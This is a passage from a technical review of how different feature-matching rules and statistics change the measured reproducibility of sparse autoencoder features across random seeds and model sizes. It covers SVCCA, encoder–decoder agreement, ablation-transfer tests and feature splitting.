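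No pairing rule would recover most of the unstable features. Their decoder vectors occupy a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable features, and that part is roughly the same across seeds. Two SAEs can therefore cover the same region with different vectors. Similarly, Wang and colleagues give an example of two layers that match as groups because they have the same span, even though some of their individual units don't match.

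### When one-to-one pairs score higher than best matches

Many-to-one matching gives every feature its best partner, so its match rate and mean matched similarity are never lower than under a one-to-one rule. Scores that a researcher later computes from the pairs can be lower.

*Semantic Convergence* compared SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2 2B and the larger Gemma-2 9B. The method came from Lan and colleagues, who in 2024 had compared two small Pythia models with each other and two Gemma models of similar size. The new study paired features by the correlation of their activations, once with greedy one-to-one pairing and once with reuse. It then scored the pairs with singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which works as follows:

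1. Put the weight vectors of A's features in a table, one row per feature, and the weight vectors of their partners in a second table, in the same order.
2. Reduce each table to its main directions of variation.
3. Find the weighted sum of the first table's columns and the weighted sum of the second table's columns that correlate most strongly across the rows. Then find the next such pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
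4. Average the correlations.

Layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one had the highest score, 0.73 with one-to-one pairs and 0.69 with reuse. Across the middle layers, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with one-to-one pairs and from 0.54 to 0.66 with reuse.

Repeated partners can explain the difference. If two features of A share a partner, their rows differ in the first table but are identical in the second, so any weighted sum of the second table's columns gives both rows the same value. For example, if four features of A and their own counterparts in B both have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some weighted sum, the correlation is 1. If the second feature instead takes the first one's partner and the fourth takes the third one's, the partners' values become 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the correlation falls to 0.89. A hub that fills hundreds of rows would lower the correlation further.

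Greedy pairing avoids repeated rows but ends with forced pairs, which should also lower the score. In the Gemma comparison, repeated rows seem to have lowered the score more than forced pairs did. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report how many features shared a partner.

The study also paired features at random, which gave average SVCCA scores between 0.005 and 0.034. Almost every score for the matched features was far higher. But random pairs are a weak baseline for pairs chosen by a search, as the section on unrelated networks explained. A proper null test would break the link between the two models and match the features again before computing SVCCA.

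The weaker baseline may matter less here than it would for a mean matched correlation, because the study chose pairs by activations and scored them by weights. But the search could still pair frequently active features with each other and rare ones with rare ones. If the weight vectors of frequent features have something in common, the SVCCA score would rise even if no individual features corresponded.

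The choice of statistic affected the result more than the choice of rule. Under one-to-one pairing, average SVCCA fell to 0.374 for layer 39, the last layer studied in the larger model. But the mean activation correlation of the pairs was highest, at 0.70, between that layer and layer 22 of the smaller model.

### Requiring the encoder and the decoder to agree

A feature's encoder vector determines which activations switch it on. Two features can add the same direction to the reconstruction while being active on different inputs, so similar decoder vectors don't guarantee that the features are the same.

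Paulo and Belrose solved the assignment problem twice, once with the cosines between encoder vectors and once with those between decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both assignments gave it the same partner and both cosines were above a threshold, usually 0.7. By this criterion, 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B. The share was lower when more features could be active at once and higher after longer training.

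The two halves of the criterion differ greatly in strength. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports them separately for SAEs on Gemma-2 2B. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. ReLU SAEs keep activity sparse with a penalty during training, and BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest activations in each batch.

| SAE type | Training tokens | Both assignments give the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines at least 0.7 |
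| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Agreement between the assignments is weak evidence because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are usually related. Researchers often set the two equal at the start of training. If they stayed equal, the encoder and decoder similarity matrices would be identical, and the two assignments would agree on every feature even if the SAEs had nothing in common. The study states formally that agreement on a partner doesn't imply a high cosine with it.

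The SAEs in this study may also have started from the same random weights. The study gives index numbers for three example pairs, and in two of them both features have the same index. If the SAEs had started from different weights, the probability of a shared index would be at most 1 in 16,384 for each pair. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and its features differ: one is active on the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, the other mainly on mathematical formatting. Both assignments could have picked up a faint trace of a shared starting point. Three examples are too few to settle this, but the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as match rates between different seeds.

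### Three statistics for the same SAEs

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* shows how much the reported rate depends on the statistic. The study trained SAEs with 1,568 features on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, using three seeds for each training recipe. It reports three statistics:

- **Mean maximum cosine** is the average of each feature's highest absolute decoder cosine with any feature of the other SAE, taken in both directions.
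- **Fraction paired** is the share of features for which that highest cosine is above 0.7.
- **Shared features** are those that pass Paulo and Belrose's criterion, with both cosines above 0.7.

Mean maximum cosine and fraction paired both allow a feature to be matched more than once. The recipes differ in two ways. In the "tied" recipes, the decoder starts as a copy of the encoder and its vectors keep a length of 1. Some recipes also penalize large weights, using either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). The last column counts only live features, which the study defines as those whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1.

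| Start | Weight penalty | Mean maximum cosine | Fraction paired | Shared, all features | Shared, live features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untied | None | 0.24 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tied | None | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Untied | L1 | 0.33 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Tied | L1 | 0.55 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Untied | L2 | 0.51 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Tied | L2 | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

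For the tied SAEs without a penalty, the fraction paired is 28 times the share of shared features. Which recipe looks better also depends on the statistic. Adding the L2 penalty to the tied recipe multiplies the share of shared features by seven but lowers the mean maximum cosine and the fraction paired. Judged by those two statistics alone, the penalty would seem to make SAEs less reproducible.

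Moving from the fraction paired to shared features forbids reusing a partner, brings in the encoder vectors, and requires the two assignments to agree. Because these changes come together, the table can't show how much each contributes. For reuse alone to explain the gap in the second row, about 28 features would have to share each partner, so dissimilar encoder vectors are probably the main cause.

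The same study trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-70M, where the L2 penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict criterion from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also switched off most of the features, reducing the number of live ones from 16,384 to 1,699 at one sparsity setting. Since 2% of 16,384 is about 330 and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, the number of shared features may not have even doubled, although the rate rose more than seventeenfold.

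### Averages after one-to-one assignment

In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed scoring the consistency of two SAEs by matching their features one-to-one and averaging the absolute cosines between the matched decoder vectors. They call this a mean correlation coefficient, although it does not correlate activations. Like any mean over all assigned pairs, it includes forced pairs, and its chance level depends on the size of the SAEs and the dimension of the vectors.

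*PhysSAE* shows why the chance level matters. It reports mean matched cosines of 0.331 to 0.371 across seeds for SAEs with 512 features trained on 128-dimensional activations, with only 1–2% of pairs above 0.7. Matching two sets of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would give a mean cosine of about 0.25. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the mean would be only about 0.12, so a score of 0.35 would be stronger evidence that the features correspond.

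In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) match features one-to-one by the cosine of their decoder vectors. They report the mean cosine of the matched pairs and the mean correlation between the paired features' activations. They tested both scores on artificial data built from known features, in 16 settings that varied the number of features and how unevenly they occurred.

Across the methods and settings, agreement between two SAEs correlated strongly with how well each recovered the true features (0.90 for decoder vectors and 0.99 for activations). This supports using agreement between seeds as a stand-in for accuracy when the true features are unknown, at least for data that resemble the artificial data.

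The activation score has an advantage that comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. The assignment maximises the decoder cosines, which raises their chance level, but it doesn't maximise the activation correlations. The effect is visible for one common kind of SAE, in which a fixed number of features are active at once, when all the true features are equally common:

| Number of features | Mean decoder cosine with the true features | Mean activation correlation with the true features |
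| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Random directions would give a mean decoder cosine of about 0.14 in the last row, so 0.18 means the SAE recovered almost nothing. The activation correlation of 0.02 shows this without a chance-level calculation. Longon and colleagues also avoided that calculation by choosing partners on one part of the data and measuring the correlation on another.

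Choi and colleagues also propose a replacement for SAEs that computes the activations separately for each input instead of predicting them with an encoder. On vision and language models, it was more consistent than the average of six kinds of SAE on both scores, by 17.6% for decoder vectors and 35.9% for activations. Both scores were computed on the same pairs, though, so they don't show whether matching features by activations would have produced different partners.

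### Crowded features

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more likely to recur across seeds in the Pythia-70M SAEs they trained. They called a feature stable if its best match reached 0.7 in both of the other seeds, and measured crowding as the feature's mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

Crowding predicted stability well. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Activation frequency ranked such pairs correctly only 61% of the time, and a classifier that combined crowding, frequency and four other statistics did so 87% of the time.

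To test whether density alone could produce this result, the researchers used the randomly rotated SAE from their null test. No pair passes 0.7 there, so they labelled the features with the highest cosines to the rotated vectors as "stable", keeping the share of stable features the same. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance.

This rules out one explanation based on density, but not all of them. If the language model's activations are concentrated in certain regions, both SAEs will place many features there, and a rotation moves one SAE's dense regions away from the other's. The researchers also compared the features' activations, which gives better evidence against accidental matches. In the most crowded tenth of features, the activations of a feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

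A feature's second-best match usually has almost no correlation with it, even in crowded regions. If a one-to-one rule assigns a feature's best match to another feature and leaves the first with its second-best match, the new partner will usually not represent the same thing. Forbidding reuse therefore worsens the match more than the drop in cosine suggests.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, other choices changed the rate far more than reuse did. The stable share was 64% when 64 features could be active at once, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. In the SAEs with 256, 69% of the features were never active, and counting only live features raised the stable share to about 16%. Lowering the threshold to suit these SAEs raised their match rate from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the 65.7–83.5% for the other two kinds.

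All the seeds also processed the training text in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably made the SAEs easier to match, so their rates may be higher than if the order had varied too.

### Whether a matched feature has the same effect

Similar vectors and similar activations don't prove that two features play the same role in the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly by removing features from vision models. (This is a different Li from the first author of the 2015 study of AlexNet.) The SAEs were trained on one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. For each feature and its Hungarian partner in an SAE from another seed, the test has four steps:

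1. Run the network on a set of images and record its output.
2. Subtract the feature's contribution, which is its activation times its decoder vector, from the chosen layer. Run the remaining layers and record the change in the output, δ.
3. Restore the layer, subtract the partner's contribution instead, and record the change, δ′.
4. Compute the error, which is the sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖² over the images divided by the sum of ‖δ‖².

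A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings:

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Pairs that pass the removal test | Pass rate among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
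| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |

A pair passed only if both cosines were above 0.7. When Li shuffled the partners among the matched features, none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE's decoder vectors were left at their random starting values.

The threshold of 0.7 therefore worked as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. The mathematics shows why. At the layer where the SAE reads the activations, the error for a pair is

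1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations over the images, and r is the size of the partner's activations relative to the feature's. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². With a decoder cosine of 0.7 and perfectly matched activations, this is 0.51, twice the limit. Reaching 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87.

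Li also tried to predict the outcome without running the later layers. A rule based on the two cosines worked best with thresholds of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. It was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on the formula above was wrong for 23 to 34. Researchers can therefore screen most matches with little compute, but they can miss differences that appear only in later layers. For one pair, the error was 0.178 at the SAE's layer and 0.451 at the output, and the mismatch persisted on new images.

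Li sampled 640 features in each of three settings, and 50, 211 and 368 of them passed with their partners in all four of the other SAEs. The 211 came from the SigLIP setting, where 41% of pairs passed. If each outcome were independent, only about 3% of features in that setting would pass all four times, but 33% did. Features therefore seem to divide into some that carry over to nearly every seed and others that carry over to almost none, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2. Li's results come from SAEs trained on only 4,000 images each, and the pass rates for language models could be quite different.

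### Dictionaries of different sizes

These seed studies compared SAEs of the same size. When one SAE is larger than the other, feature splitting becomes important. A small SAE might have one feature for punctuation where a large one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks.

Suppose a feature in the small SAE splits into m features in the large one, any two of which have a cosine of c, and that the original feature points in the direction of their sum. Its cosine with each of them is

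√((1 + (m − 1)c) / m).

Suppose a general feature points along the sum of m specific features of equal length. If every pair of specific features has a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between each one and the general feature is 0.79 for four features and 0.75 for eight, and it never falls below 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, all the specific features therefore match the general one if the rule allows reuse, however many there are. If the specific features are perpendicular, their cosine with the general feature is 1/√m, as in Longon and colleagues' calculation, so three or more all fail whether or not the rule allows reuse.

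Now suppose that the small SAE has 1,000 features and that each one splits into four in the large SAE, with c = 0.5:

| Rule | Match rate for the small SAE | Match rate for the large SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best match with reuse | 100% | 100% |
| One-to-one assignment | 100% | 25% |

The large SAE has lost nothing from the small one, and each of its features has a clear parent there. The one-to-one rate is 25% because the small SAE has a quarter as many features. The rate couldn't be higher even if all 4,000 features of the large SAE were copies of features in the small one.

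Soft matching works well here because each general feature can divide its weight equally among its four specific ones. It works less well when some features split more than others, for the same reason that networks X and Z scored lower when Z had unequal numbers of copies.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, describe a related problem, feature absorption, in which a feature tied to a particular word activates in place of a more general feature on that word. Absorption should lower similarity even when features don't compete for partners, so letting several features match the same partner can't fix it. The general feature's activations will correlate less well with those of its counterpart in an SAE without absorption, and the specific feature's decoder vector will contain a part that its counterpart lacks.

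SAEs of the same size can also split features differently, which would lower the one-to-one rate just as the unequal numbers of face filters do in the 2015 study's example. This seems uncommon in the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, since forbidding reuse lowered their match rate so little.

Li also tested for splitting by trying to replace a feature with several features of the other SAE. One method added features one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error. The number of pairs that passed rose only from 1,057 to 1,058 for SigLIP and from 1,790 to 1,795 for DINOv2 layer 11, and it did not change for DINOv2 layer 6. A fitted weighted sum of all of the other SAE's features did a little better, with 1,104 passes for SigLIP, 1,852 for DINOv2 layer 11 and 345 for DINOv2 layer 6. But among pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or below, it turned at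 most 11 failures into passes in any setting. Splitting therefore seems to explain few of the failures between SAEs of the same size.

The size of the SAEs affected the rate much more. On the same layer of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed the removal test when both SAEs had 6,144 features and 70% when both had 3,072. A larger SAE has more room for features that an SAE trained from another seed doesn't reproduce, so a rate measured for one size may not hold for another.

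For SAEs of unequal size, the effect of allowing reuse depends on the direction of the comparison, as the example with 1,000 features shows. *Semantic Convergence* allows reuse to test whether the features of a smaller set all have counterparts in a larger one. In that direction there are more than enough possible partners, so forbidding reuse usually lowers the reported rate only slightly.
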